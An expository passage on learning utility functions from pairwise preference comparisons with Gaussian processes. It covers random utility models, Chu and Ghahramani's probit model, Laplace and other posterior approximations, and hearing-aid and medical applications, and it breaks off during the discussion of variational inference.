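# Gaussian process models of utility learned from preference comparisons, for one person and for many

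## Preference statements, utility and Gaussian processes

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what people like from their choices. The data are usually comparisons, in which a person picks one of two items. A statistical model can use these choices to estimate a utility function, which assigns each item a number that is higher the more the person likes it. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and it lets a model estimate the utility function without fixing the function's shape in advance.

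Fitting hearing aids is a typical application. An audiologist starts from a prescription, a formula that uses a patient's hearing thresholds to set the amplification (gain) in each frequency band. The formulas rest largely on population data, and nearly half of hearing-aid users report that they are not satisfied with their fitting, according to Tasnim, Ni and colleagues (2024) in *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification*. Audiologists fine-tune the settings for each patient, but they have no standard method, and there are many possible settings. Ni, Lobarinas and Kehtarnavaz (2024), in *Efficient Personalization of Amplification in Hearing Aids via Multi-band Bayesian Machine Learning*, allowed eight gain levels in each of five frequency bands, which makes 8⁵ = 32,768 settings and about 537 million pairs of settings. With an earlier method from the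 same group, a listener needed about an hour to make some 200 comparisons, and clinics seldom have that much time. In a survey of 251 audiologists cited in *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners*, 58% used the manufacturer's default for noise reduction and 38% relied on their own expertise.

Listeners' answers are also inconsistent. Whitmer, Caswell-Midwinter and Naylor (2021), in *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments*, played 29 experienced hearing-aid users pairs of successive segments from a Sherlock Holmes story. The second segment had 6 or 12 decibels more or less gain in one frequency band, and the listener judged it better, worse or no different. Each listener judged every adjustment ten times, and the judgments counted as reliable if at least seven of the ten agreed. With two-second segments, the median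 listener was reliable on 67% of the adjustments. This rose to 75% with four-second segments but no further with six-second ones. Agreement between listeners was only fair to moderate.

Scores seem to contain more information than comparisons, but people may take longer to give them and make more errors. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on an online labour market, each with 100 people randomly assigned to score or compare items. They converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups. When judging the frequency of piano notes, people who compared had a 20% error rate and took a median of 66 seconds, while those who scored had a 31% error rate and took 134 seconds. Comparing was faster and less error-prone in all seven tasks. However, five of the tasks had correct answers, and preferences do not. In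 the other two, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of image-search results, "error" meant disagreement between people, and comparing reduced it only modestly (from 31% to 29% and from 27% to 22%). A single comparison also yields at most one bit of information. Shah and colleagues concluded that comparisons give better estimates overall only when their noise is low enough to make up for this.

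### Preference statements and utility functions

A preference statement is an answer of the form "a rather than b", written a ≻ b, without a score. The items can be anything a person can compare, and a feature vector x describes each one. For a hearing aid, x could be the five gains.

A utility function u represents a person's preferences if a ≻ b holds exactly when u(a) > u(b). Not every pattern of preferences has such a function. On a finite set of items, as Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) explain in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, one exists if and only if the preferences meet two conditions:

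- Asymmetry: if a ≻ b, then not b ≻ a.
- Negative transitivity: if a ≻ b, then for any other item c, either a ≻ c or c ≻ b (or both).

The conditions suffice for a finite set of items because we can define an item's utility as the number of items that the person likes less. If a ≻ b, the two conditions together imply that a is preferred to b and to every item that b is preferred to, so a has the higher count. Conversely, if a has the higher count, there is some item c for which a ≻ c but not b ≻ c. By negative transitivity, a ≻ c implies that a ≻ b or b ≻ c, so a ≻ b. Infinite sets need further conditions. People sometimes violate negative transitivity, for instance when a listener can hear a 6-decibel change but neither of the 3-decibel steps that make it up.

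Utility at this stage is ordinal, which means that it ranks the items but the sizes of the gaps between them have no meaning. If u represents a person's preferences, so does g(u) for any increasing function g. For example, utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for three settings represent the same preferences as utilities of 1, 10 and 1,000.

### Random utility and the two choice formulas

A fixed utility function cannot account for a listener who prefers a on seven trials and b on the other three. Random utility models add noise. In the scheme that L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) describe in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, a person perceives each item's value with an error and prefers the item with the higher perceived value. Economists often read the noise differently. In the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), the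 random term stands for the part of a person's utility that the researcher does not know, so the person may be quite certain about a choice that looks random from outside. The algebra is the same either way:

P(a ≻ b) = P(u(a) + ε_a > u(b) + ε_b) = P(ε_b − ε_a < u(a) − u(b))

Here ε_a and ε_b are the noise terms, and only the distribution of their difference matters. If both are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ, their difference is Gaussian with standard deviation √2 σ. The result is the probit formula, in which Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

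P(a ≻ b) = Φ( (u(a) − u(b)) / (√2 σ) )

The other common choice is the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−e^(−t)). It has a rationale of its own. If a sensation is the average of many small independent stimuli, its distribution approaches a Gaussian, whereas if it is the largest of them, the limit for many common kinds of stimuli is a Gumbel distribution. To find the choice probability, write d for u(a) − u(b). For a given value t of ε_a, the person prefers a if ε_b is below t + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−(t+d))). Averaging over t, with the substitution s = e^(−t), leaves the integral of exp(−s(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This is the logistic formula:

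P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b)))) = e^(u(a)) / (e^(u(a)) + e^(u(b)))

For pairs, it is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Many of the reward models that developers use to train language models use the same formula, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026).

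Suppose that setting a has utility 1.5 for a listener and setting b has utility 0.5. The Bradley-Terry formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so the listener would pick a about seven times in ten. The probit formula with σ = 1 gives Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76. Part of that gap comes from a difference in scale, because standard Gumbel noise has a variance of about 1.64 and the Gaussian noise here has a variance of 1. With equal variances, the probit formula gives 0.71, and both formulas give 0.95 for a utility difference of 3. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data almost equally well, so the choice between them can be based on convenience.

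Both formulas depend only on differences in utility, so adding the same constant to every item's utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. So does multiplying all the utilities and the noise by the same positive number, as Lurkin shows in the lecture slides *Binary choice*. The modeller therefore has to fix the scale of the noise by convention. Other increasing transformations can change the probabilities. Squaring the two utilities in the example keeps a ahead of b but widens the gap from 1 to 2, which raises the Bradley-Terry probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

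Random utility models thus give meaning to the size of a difference in utility, which the ordinal theory did not. The size depends on how consistently the person chooses and on the assumed shape of the noise. Two items are far apart in utility if the person rarely reverses the choice between them. This distance may not match how much the choice matters to the person. For example, a listener might reliably prefer one of two settings but hardly care which one the audiologist installs.

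### Gaussian processes and kernels

The basic Bradley-Terry model has a separate utility for each item, which leaves n − 1 free parameters for n items once the arbitrary constant is fixed. With 32,768 settings, 200 answers cannot estimate all these utilities, because most settings would never appear in a comparison. If utility is instead a function of the features, an answer about one setting is also evidence about similar settings. A Gaussian process expresses that similarity probabilistically.

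Before a person has answered any questions, the utility u(x) of an item x is unknown, and a Gaussian distribution with mean zero can describe the uncertainty. For two items, a joint Gaussian distribution also needs a covariance, which measures how strongly the two utilities tend to be high or low together. A Gaussian process (GP) extends this to all items. It is a probability distribution over functions such that, for any finite list of items x₁, …, xₙ, the values u(x₁), …, u(xₙ) are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, which modellers usually set to zero, gives the expected values. The kernel k(x, x') gives the covariance of u(x) and u(x'), and its values for all pairs in the list form an n × n matrix K. The kernel must be positive definite so that no weighted sum of utilities has a negative variance.

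A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel. For a single feature it is

k(x, x') = s² exp( −(x − x')² / (2ℓ²) )

where s² is the prior variance of each utility and ℓ is the length-scale, the distance over which utilities stay strongly related. Take the gain in one frequency band as the feature, with s² = 1 and ℓ = 6 decibels. Two settings 3 decibels apart have covariance exp(−9/72) ≈ 0.88. Two settings 18 decibels apart have covariance exp(−324/72) ≈ 0.01. If someone could reveal that the utility at +3 decibels is exactly 1, the expected utility at +6 would rise from 0 to 0.88 and its standard deviation would fall from 1 to 0.47. The same revelation about a setting 18 decibels away would leave the expectation and the uncertainty almost where they were.

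Functions have many bumps when the length-scale is short and become gentle curves as it increases. Each feature can have its own length-scale, and a very long one makes that feature almost irrelevant. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that kernels also exist for images and graphs, so the items need not be lists of numbers.

Learning from answers then follows Bayes' rule. The prior is the GP itself, which describes how plausible each utility function is before any answers arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the person's answers under a given utility function. If the noise is independent from one comparison to the next, it is a product with one probit or logistic factor for each answer. The posterior is the distribution over utility functions after the answers have come in, and it is proportional to the product of the other two:

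p(u | answers) ∝ p(answers | u) × p(u)

The posterior gives an estimate of each item's utility and a measure of the remaining uncertainty. If people gave scores with Gaussian noise, the posterior would still be a Gaussian process, with an exact formula. Comparisons instead contribute probit or logistic factors, which are not Gaussian functions of u, so the posterior is not Gaussian.

In their hearing-aid study, Ni and colleagues used a squared-exponential kernel, the probit formula and a separate utility function for each frequency band. Eight levels in one band form 28 pairs. The researchers learned about all five bands at the same time, so they needed only 28 comparisons per listener, which took less than ten minutes. Eight people with hearing loss then preferred their personal settings to the standard prescription six times as often, on average, as the reverse. Needing so few comparisons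 relies on the assumption that a listener's preference in one band does not depend on the gain in the others. The researchers checked this assumption on simulated listeners, whose preferences followed a formula the researchers had chosen, so it may not hold for real listeners.

A Gaussian process is one of several ways to represent a utility function. A parametric model has a fixed form and a fixed number of parameters. The simplest is linear, u(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅, with one weight for each frequency band. A neural network of a given size is also parametric, but has far more weights. The form limits what a parametric model can express. A linear utility, for example, only rises or only falls as a gain increases. It could not represent the preferences of the woman in Benavoli and Azzimonti's example, who has three favourite room temperatures, for exercise, work and rest. A GP is nonparametric,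 meaning its complexity grows with the data, so it can reproduce any consistent set of answers exactly. It still makes assumptions, because the kernel determines which functions are plausible where there are no answers. A semi-parametric model writes utility as a weighted sum of kernels centred on the items in the data, u(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). The weights αᵢ are ordinary parameters and the utility is linear in them, but the number of terms and their positions depend on those items.

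## Learning one person's utility function from comparisons

Most methods in this field build on a model Chu and Ghahramani introduced in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005). It puts a Gaussian process prior on one person's utility function and uses a probit formula for the probability of each answer. Given m preference statements about n distinct items, the model gives a probability for the answer to any further comparison, even one between items the person has never seen.

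### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Write u for the list of unknown utilities u(x₁), …, u(xₙ) of the items in the data. The prior is a Gaussian process with mean zero, so u has a joint Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix K. Its density is proportional to

exp( −½ uᵀK⁻¹u )

The quantity uᵀK⁻¹u is small when the utilities are near zero and similar items have similar utilities. If two items' utilities have variance 1 and covariance 0.607, the prior density is about seven times as high when both utilities are 1 as when one is 1 and the other is −1.

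Chu and Ghahramani used the squared-exponential kernel with the prior variance fixed at 1, in the form

k(x, x') = exp( −(κ/2) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x'ⱼ)² )

where j runs over the features. The parameter κ equals 1/ℓ², so a large κ means a short length-scale.

For the likelihood, they used the probit formula, with noise of variance σ² on each utility:

P(v ≻ w | u) = Φ(z), with z = (u(v) − u(w)) / (√2 σ)

The noise is independent across comparisons, so the likelihood of all the answers is the product Φ(z₁) × … × Φ(z_m). The prior variance can be fixed at 1 without loss of generality, because the answers depend only on how large the utilities are relative to the noise.

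Taking the logarithm of the posterior, changing the sign and dropping constants gives the function

S(u) = −Σₖ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ uᵀK⁻¹u

The utilities that minimise S are the most probable ones given the answers. The first term falls as the utilities of winners rise above those of losers. When the answers are consistent, this term has no minimum on its own, because widening every gap always improves the fit. The second term gives S a minimum by penalising large utilities and sharp differences between similar items.

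### An exact example with three items

With a single answer, the posterior probabilities have an exact formula. Suppose three items lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 on one feature, such as three gain levels. The kernel is exp(−(x − x')²/2), so neighbours have covariance e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 and the outer two items have covariance e^(−2) ≈ 0.135. The noise variance σ² is 0.5, so √2 σ = 1. The person has compared only items 0 and 1, and answered 1 ≻ 0.

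Before the answer, the difference u(1) − u(0) has mean zero and variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.787. The person compares noisy values, and the two noise terms add 2σ² = 1 to the variance, so the noisy difference D has variance 1.787. The answer 1 ≻ 0 means D is positive. If someone repeats the question, the person's answer depends on another noisy difference, D′, which contains the same utilities but new noise. The covariance of D and D′ is therefore 0.787, and their correlation is r = 0.787/1.787 ≈ 0.440.

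The person repeats the answer if D′ is also positive. By symmetry, the probability of this, given that D is positive, equals the probability that D and D′ have the same sign. Sheppard's formula gives it as

½ + arcsin(r)/π

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives a short geometric proof of the formula. Two Gaussian variables with variance 1 and correlation r behave like the components of a randomly oriented arrow along two fixed directions separated by an angle of arccos(r). The components have opposite signs exactly when the line perpendicular to the arrow passes between the two directions. This happens with probability arccos(r)/π, so the components have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π. With r = 0.440, the probability of getting the same answer again is about 0.645.

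This is not much above one half because the model assumes that the person's answers are noisy. The prior standard deviation of the utility difference is 0.89 and the standard deviation of the noise is 1, so a single answer could easily be the result of noise.

For the question of 2 against 0, the only new ingredient is the covariance between u(2) − u(0) and u(1) − u(0). Multiplying out gives

k(2, 1) − k(2, 0) − k(0, 1) + k(0, 0) = 0.607 − 0.135 − 0.607 + 1 = 0.865

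The noisy difference between items 2 and 0 has variance 2 − 2 × 0.135 + 1 = 2.729. The correlation is 0.865/√(1.787 × 2.729) ≈ 0.392, and the probability of 2 ≻ 0 is about 0.628. The same steps work for any pair, including a pair with a distant item at position 10:

| Next answer | Covariance with u(1) − u(0) | Correlation r | Probability after 1 ≻ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ≻ 0 again | 0.787 | 0.440 | 0.645 |
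| 2 ≻ 0 | 0.865 | 0.392 | 0.628 |
| 10 ≻ 0 | 0.393 | 0.170 | 0.554 |
| 2 ≻ 1 | 0.078 | 0.043 | 0.514 |

Item 2 has never appeared in a comparison, yet the model gives it almost as high a probability of being preferred to item 0 as it gives item 1. There are two reasons, and the row for item 10 helps separate them. Item 10 has almost no covariance with items 0 and 1, so its expected utility stays at zero. Its probability of being preferred to item 0 is still 0.554, because item 0 lost a comparison and its expected utility fell. Item 2's probability is higher, at 0.628, because under the kernel it is much more similar to item 1, which won the comparison, than to item 0.

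In the last row, item 2 is slightly more likely than not to beat item 1, even though item 1 is the only item that has won a comparison. The exact expected utilities are −0.23 for item 0, 0.23 for item 1 and 0.28 for item 2. Item 1 is close to item 0, which lost, and this lowers item 1's expected utility. Item 2 is far enough from item 0 to avoid most of this effect. A smooth function that rises from item 0 to item 1 is a little more likely to keep rising than to turn down. This preference for item 2 comes entirely from the kernel, so a modeller who thought it unreasonable would have to change the kernel.

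More answers can turn such weak predictions into firm ones. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated answers from the woman with three favourite room temperatures, using a probit model with a little noise. After 19 answers, two of them wrong and none involving 18 degrees, it was unclear from the model whether 18 or 20 degrees had the higher utility for her. After 40 answers, the model correctly predicted that 20 did, with a probability of nearly 1.

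### Finding the peak of the posterior

With many answers, the exact probabilities involve integrals in many dimensions, so Chu and Ghahramani approximated the posterior, starting from its peak, which is the minimum of S. A minimum is easy to find when the function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction like a bowl, because a search can't get stuck in a false minimum.

To show that S is convex, we start with the term for one answer, −ln Φ(z). Its second derivative is ψ(z)(ψ(z) + z), where ψ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z) and φ is the standard normal density. The factor ψ(z) is positive, and it equals the average of −Z for a standard normal variable Z, given that Z is below z. Every such −Z is greater than −z, so ψ(z) is greater than −z and the factor ψ(z) + z is also positive. Each answer therefore adds upward curvature along the difference between its two items and none in other directions.

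In matrix form, the second derivatives of S are K⁻¹ + Λ, where Λ collects the contributions of the answers. If y is any change in the utilities, the curvature that the answers add in the direction y is

yᵀΛy = Σₖ ωₖ (y(vₖ) − y(wₖ))², with ωₖ = ψ(zₖ)(ψ(zₖ) + zₖ) / (2σ²)

A sum of squares with positive weights cannot be negative. The prior adds K⁻¹, which has positive curvature in every direction as long as K is positive definite, so S has exactly one minimum. Chu and Ghahramani suggest finding it with the Newton-Raphson method, which repeatedly approximates S by the quadratic surface that matches its slope and curvature at the current point, then moves to the minimum of that surface.

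Every term in the formula for yᵀΛy is zero if y raises all utilities by the same amount, so comparisons can't determine the overall level of utility. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive KappaSharp*, generalise this by drawing items as points and comparisons as lines between them. If a person has compared A with B and C with D, but has never compared an item of one pair with an item of the other, the likelihood does not change when the utilities of A and B rise by the same amount. The answers therefore give information only about differences within a connected group, and how the groups relate depends on the prior. In general, if n items form k connected groups, the answers constrain n − k directions, however many times the person repeats the same comparisons.

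At the minimum the slope of S is zero, which gives the most probable utilities the form

û = Kβ

Each answer adds ψ(zₖ)/(√2 σ) to the winner's entry of β and subtracts the same amount from the loser's. This amount is larger when the answer was less probable under the model, so surprising answers change the utilities more. When √2 σ = 1, it is 0.80 if the items have equal estimated utility (z = 0), 0.004 if the winner was the clear favourite (z = 3), and 3.3 if the winner was the clear underdog (z = −3).

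In the three-item example, item 1 has weight c and item 0 has weight −c. The utility difference d at the peak satisfies d = 0.787 × ψ(d), which gives d ≈ 0.430 and c ≈ 0.546.

### The Laplace approximation and predictions

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak, û, with covariance matrix (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, where Λ is evaluated at û. If the curvature at the peak is sharp, the posterior falls away quickly on both sides, so the variance is small.

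In the example, the variance of u(1) − u(0) falls from 0.787 to 0.555, close to the exact value of 0.566. The approximation is less accurate about the centre, because it puts the mean of the difference at the peak, 0.430, while the exact posterior mean is 0.470. The answer 1 ≻ 0 makes negative differences much less plausible but leaves large positive ones almost unaffected, so the exact posterior is skewed, whereas a Gaussian is symmetric. Other approximations, such as drawing random samples from the posterior, can capture the skew but require more computation.

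To predict the answer for an unseen pair a and b, the model first extends the posterior to their utilities. Let k_a be the list of kernel values between a and the n items in the data. The expected utility of a is

μ(a) = k_aᵀβ = Σᵢ βᵢ k(a, xᵢ)

so each item in the data raises or lowers μ(a) according to its weight and its similarity to a. The posterior covariance of the two utilities is

V(a, b) = k(a, b) − k_aᵀ(K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹k_b

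Strictly, Λ has no inverse, since adding a constant to all utilities changes none of the answers. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a small number to its diagonal. One can also replace (K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ with (I + ΛK)⁻¹Λ, where I is the identity matrix. The two are equal when Λ has an inverse, and the second works even when it doesn't.

The final step averages the probit formula over the remaining uncertainty about the utilities. This average has a simple form, because a Gaussian utility difference plus Gaussian noise is again Gaussian:

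P(a ≻ b | answers) ≈ Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / σ* ), with σ*² = 2σ² + V(a, a) + V(b, b) − 2V(a, b)

The denominator includes both the person's inconsistency and the model's uncertainty about the utilities. When a and b are far from anything in the data, their utilities have large variances and the probability moves towards one half. Plugging only the most probable utilities into the probit formula would ignore this uncertainty and give overconfident predictions.

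For a repeat of 1 against 0, the formula gives Φ(0.430/√1.555) ≈ 0.635, and the exact value is 0.645. For 2 against 0, it gives Φ(0.472/√2.449) ≈ 0.619, and the exact value is 0.628. Both approximations are too close to 0.5 by about one percentage point.

### Choosing the kernel widths and the noise

The predictions depend on the hyperparameters κ and σ, which describe the prior and the noise. The modeller seldom knows their values in advance, and the utilities are uncertain even when κ and σ are fixed. A fully Bayesian treatment would average the predictions over all plausible values of κ and σ. Chu and Ghahramani judged that this might take too much computation and instead chose the values with the highest evidence, also called the marginal likelihood. The evidence is the probability of the observed answers under the model, averaged over the prior on utility functions.

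The Laplace approximation supplies a formula for it:

P(answers | κ, σ) ≈ exp(−S(û)) × |I + KΛ|^(−1/2)

The first factor is high when some plausible utility function explains the answers well. The second is low when the answers have greatly narrowed down the utilities. It penalises very flexible priors, which spread their probability over so many functions that few fit any particular set of answers.

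In the example, the formula gives 0.593 × 0.839 ≈ 0.497. The exact evidence is one half because the prior treats items 0 and 1 alike. This is true for any kernel width and any noise level, so one answer contains no information about either.

Two answers give some information about the length-scale and the noise variance. Suppose that the person says 1 ≻ 0 and 1 ≻ 2, which puts a peak in the middle. By Sheppard's formula, the evidence is 0.293 for a length-scale of 0.5, 0.243 for a length-scale of 1 and 0.237 for a length-scale of 3. It is highest for the shortest length-scale because bumps are more common there. If instead the person contradicts herself, saying 1 ≻ 0 and then 0 ≻ 1, the evidence rises from 0.177 with σ² = 0.5 to 0.238 with σ² = 5, since contradictions are more likely when there is more noise. These ratios are small, and it takes many answers for their product to clearly favor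 one setting. With only a few answers, a poor setting may have the highest evidence.

A single κ treats all features alike. Chu and Ghahramani also tried a kernel with a separate κⱼ for each feature:

k(x, x') = exp( −½ Σⱼ κⱼ (xⱼ − x'ⱼ)² )

Choosing each κⱼ by the evidence, a technique called automatic relevance determination, can show which features matter. For a hearing aid with five frequency bands, it could show that a listener cares about the gain in only two of them.

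With d features there are now d + 1 hyperparameters, too many for a grid search. The approximate evidence has closed-form derivatives, so a gradient-based optimizer can search for its maximum. Chu and Ghahramani optimized ln κ and ln σ, which keeps κ and σ positive. Unlike S, the evidence may have several local optima, so they recommended trying several starting points and keeping the result with the highest evidence. They usually started at σ = 1 and κ = 1/d.

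### Why the cost depends on the items

Computing the evidence and the predictions requires operations such as inverting an n × n matrix or finding its determinant. The time for these grows as n³, so doubling the number of distinct items makes them take about eight times as long. The number of comparisons m has much less effect, because each comparison changes only two entries of β and four of Λ, which takes a small, fixed amount of time regardless of n.

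For one frequency band with eight gain levels, K has 8 rows and 8 columns whether the listener answers 28 questions or 2,800. K includes only settings that appear in a comparison, so 200 comparisons give it at most 400 rows and 400 columns, while a matrix for all 32,768 hearing-aid settings would have more than a billion entries. The model can still predict the utility of any other setting from its kernel values with the compared settings.

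The advantage depends on people comparing the same items repeatedly. If every question introduces two new items, n equals 2m and the time grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. Shao and colleagues point out that this often happens when a program chooses each pair freely from a continuous range of settings.

### The 2005 experiments

Chu and Ghahramani compared their model with constraint classification, which turns each preference statement into two labelled examples and trains a support vector machine (SVM) on them. An SVM separates two classes of examples by a boundary with the widest possible margin. Both methods used the squared-exponential kernel. They chose the Gaussian process's hyperparameters by the evidence and the SVM's settings by five-fold cross-validation, which tests each candidate setting on held-out parts of the training data.

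They took five standard data sets, drew between 100 and 1,000 training pairs from each and tested the predictions on 20,000 pairs. The table lists the mean percentage of wrong predictions over 20 random draws. The standard deviations ranged from 0.35 to 2.29 percentage points and were largest for Pyrimidines, which had the fewest training pairs.

| Data set | GP, one width | SVM | GP, a width per feature | Features | Training pairs |
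|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 14.43 | 16.01 | 16.56 | 27 | 100 |
| Triazines | 17.78 | 20.37 | 18.26 | 60 | 300 |
| MachineCpu | 12.12 | 15.31 | 12.86 | 6 | 500 |
| Boston Housing | 12.85 | 13.30 | 10.44 | 13 | 700 |
| Abalone | 17.29 | 18.76 | 17.35 | 10 | 1,000 |

The Gaussian process with one width had a lower mean error than the SVM on all five datasets. The difference was statistically significant at the 1% level for Triazines, MachineCpu and Abalone, but not for Pyrimidines or Boston Housing. The gains were moderate. On MachineCpu, the Gaussian process's error rate was about one-fifth lower than the SVM's.

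Separate widths clearly helped only on Boston Housing, where they cut the error from 12.85% to 10.44%. On Pyrimidines, the mean error rose by two percentage points. That model had 28 hyperparameters and only 100 answers to fit them with, so overfitting is a plausible explanation.

Chu and Ghahramani generated these answers from data sets made for regression (predicting a number from features), rather than by asking people. They treated the item with the higher number as the preferred one. Such answers never contradict each other, so a utility function that explains them is certain to exist. The experiments therefore show that the model can recover a hidden ranking from comparisons, but they don't test how well the probit formula describes human inconsistency.

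The timing test used human judgments only indirectly. Experts had graded 201 medical documents as definitely, possibly or not relevant to a query, and Chu and Ghahramani paired documents with different grades. They described each document by 576 word frequencies, used a linear kernel and varied the number of training pairs from 100 to 1,000. The Gaussian process and the SVM had similar error rates. The SVM's computing time grew roughly with the number of pairs to the power 2.2, so ten times as many pairs took about 160 times as long, while the Gaussian process's time hardly changed.

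This test suited the Gaussian process well because there were only 201 documents to compare. A hundred random pairs would include about 125 of them, so the computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of documents, could rise only about fourfold across the whole range. The times are also for a single fit of each model, whereas a complete analysis needs many fits, to search for hyperparameters for one model and to cross-validate the other.

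The 2005 paper extends the model to preferences between labels, such as whether a news story is better described as sport or as politics. Each label has its own Gaussian process over the items. This version predicted preferences between labels significantly better than the SVM on two of five classification data sets. In simulated tasks where an agent ranks up to ten actions, it was clearly more accurate, especially when there were many actions. The answers in these experiments again came from known classes or a random utility table.

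### The model in current use

Two decades later, the pairwise Gaussian process is still a standard model. Menn and colleagues call it the standard choice in many methods of preferential Bayesian optimisation, in which a program chooses each comparison based on earlier answers to find a person's favourite item. Shao and colleagues describe the same model, fitted with the Laplace approximation, as the standard approach.

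Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned a motorised hip support to each wearer's liking. Six numbers described how the support's turning force changes over a stride, and the wearer compared two settings at a time. After 20 rounds, the method had found the wearers' preferred settings with 90.7% accuracy in validation. The researchers fixed the kernel width and the noise beforehand, which avoided estimating them from so few answers. They also modified the kernel so that the utility of the initial setting is always zero, which removes the arbitrary constant that comparisons cannot determine.

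Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) use the model to weigh a treatment's benefits against its side effects in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*. Each item is a complete outcome for a patient with Parkinson's disease, described by 13 scores for symptoms such as tremor, hallucinations and poor sleep. A clinician would say which of two outcomes is better. The researchers model one average clinician, without separate utility functions for clinicians who disagree, and have tested the method on partly simulated data. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses the same prior, probit formula and Laplace approximation, but its items are language models, which it matches to the people who use them.

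The most common complaint about the model is that its results are hard to interpret. A fitted utility is a sum over all the items in the data, and the weights give a patient or doctor little idea of why one option scores higher than another. *DT-PBO* (2025) keeps the probit formula and the Laplace approximation but replaces the Gaussian process with a small decision tree, which splits the items by thresholds on their features. On eight test functions, it found good items about as quickly as methods based on Gaussian processes, particularly where the utility was rugged. A Gaussian process can also be easy to interpret if its kernel is a sum of kernels, one for each feature. The hearing-aid model with one utility function per frequency band has this form, so an audiologist can plot five curves and see which gain the listener prefers in each band.

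## Computing the posterior and handling more data

The Laplace approximation is one way to handle a non-Gaussian posterior. The main alternatives are expectation propagation, variational inference and random sampling. These methods all give similar results when a person's answers are noisy, but they can differ widely when the answers are consistent.

### Why the posterior is not Gaussian

For items 0 and 1 from the three-item example, the prior is like a smooth hill over the plane of possible values of u(0) and u(1). Suppose first that the person answers without noise. The answer 1 ≻ 0 rules out every point where u(1) is below u(0) and leaves the relative plausibility of the remaining points unchanged. Half the hill disappears, and the other half ends in a cliff along the line u(1) = u(0). Benavoli and Azzimonti show that any set of consistent, noise-free answers produces a truncated Gaussian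 of this kind, with one straight cut for each answer.

If the answer is noisy, we multiply the prior by Φ((u(1) − u(0))/(√2 σ)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the difference u(1) − u(0) grows. This shifts probability towards higher values of the difference without ruling out any value. With or without noise, the answer changes only the distribution of the difference. The sum u(0) + u(1) keeps its Gaussian prior because, in this example, it is independent of the difference.

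The noise level determines how far the posterior is from a Gaussian. Skewness, a measure of asymmetry, is zero for every Gaussian and about 1 for half a bell curve. After one answer, the skewness of the utility difference is only 0.10 with the noise variance used so far, σ² = 0.5, but 0.95 with σ² = 0.005.

### Three Gaussian approximations

Laplace, expectation propagation and the usual form of variational inference all replace the posterior with a Gaussian, but they choose it by different criteria. The low-noise case shows the consequences. After the single answer 1 ≻ 0 with σ² = 0.005, the methods give these results for the difference u(1) − u(0) and for the probability that the person would give the same answer again:

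| Method | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Probability of the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Laplace | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Expectation propagation | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Variational inference | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The exact mean comes from a formula in Wu and Gardner (2026), *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*. When the prior means are zero, the expected utility of any item x after one answer is

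E[u(x) | a ≻ b] = 0.798 × Cov(u(x), u(a) − u(b)) / √(Var(u(a) − u(b)) + 2σ²)

An item's expected utility therefore rises if its utility has a positive covariance with the winner's utility minus the loser's, and falls if the covariance is negative.

The Laplace approximation does badly here because it centres its Gaussian on the posterior's peak. The exact posterior is close to half a bell curve, with its peak next to the cut and most of its area further out. The approximation puts the mean at a third of its true value, so the model's predictions are much too uncertain for a person who is very consistent.

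Expectation propagation approximates the answers one at a time. It gives each answer a Gaussian factor in place of the probit factor and then improves these stand-ins in turn:

1. Remove one answer's Gaussian factor from the current approximation.
2. Put the true probit factor in its place, and compute the mean and variance of the result.
3. Choose a new Gaussian factor that produces the same mean and variance.
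4. Move to the next answer, and keep going round until the factors settle.

With only one answer, the mean and variance are exact by construction. The predicted probability is still wrong, because a Gaussian with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.54 has about 10% of its area below zero, compared with less than 4% for the exact posterior. The method can also use other kinds of information. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) adds a second set of Gaussian factors for the requirement that utility be monotonic.

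Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. It picks the Gaussian q that maximises a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

E_q[ ln p(answers | u) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is larger when q fits the answers better. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. Maximising the bound is equivalent to minimising the divergence from q to the true posterior. That divergence becomes very large if q gives much probability to values the posterior almost excludes, so the best q puts little probability near or beyond the cut. It also misses the posterior's long upper tail, and in the example its standard deviation is about a quarter too small.

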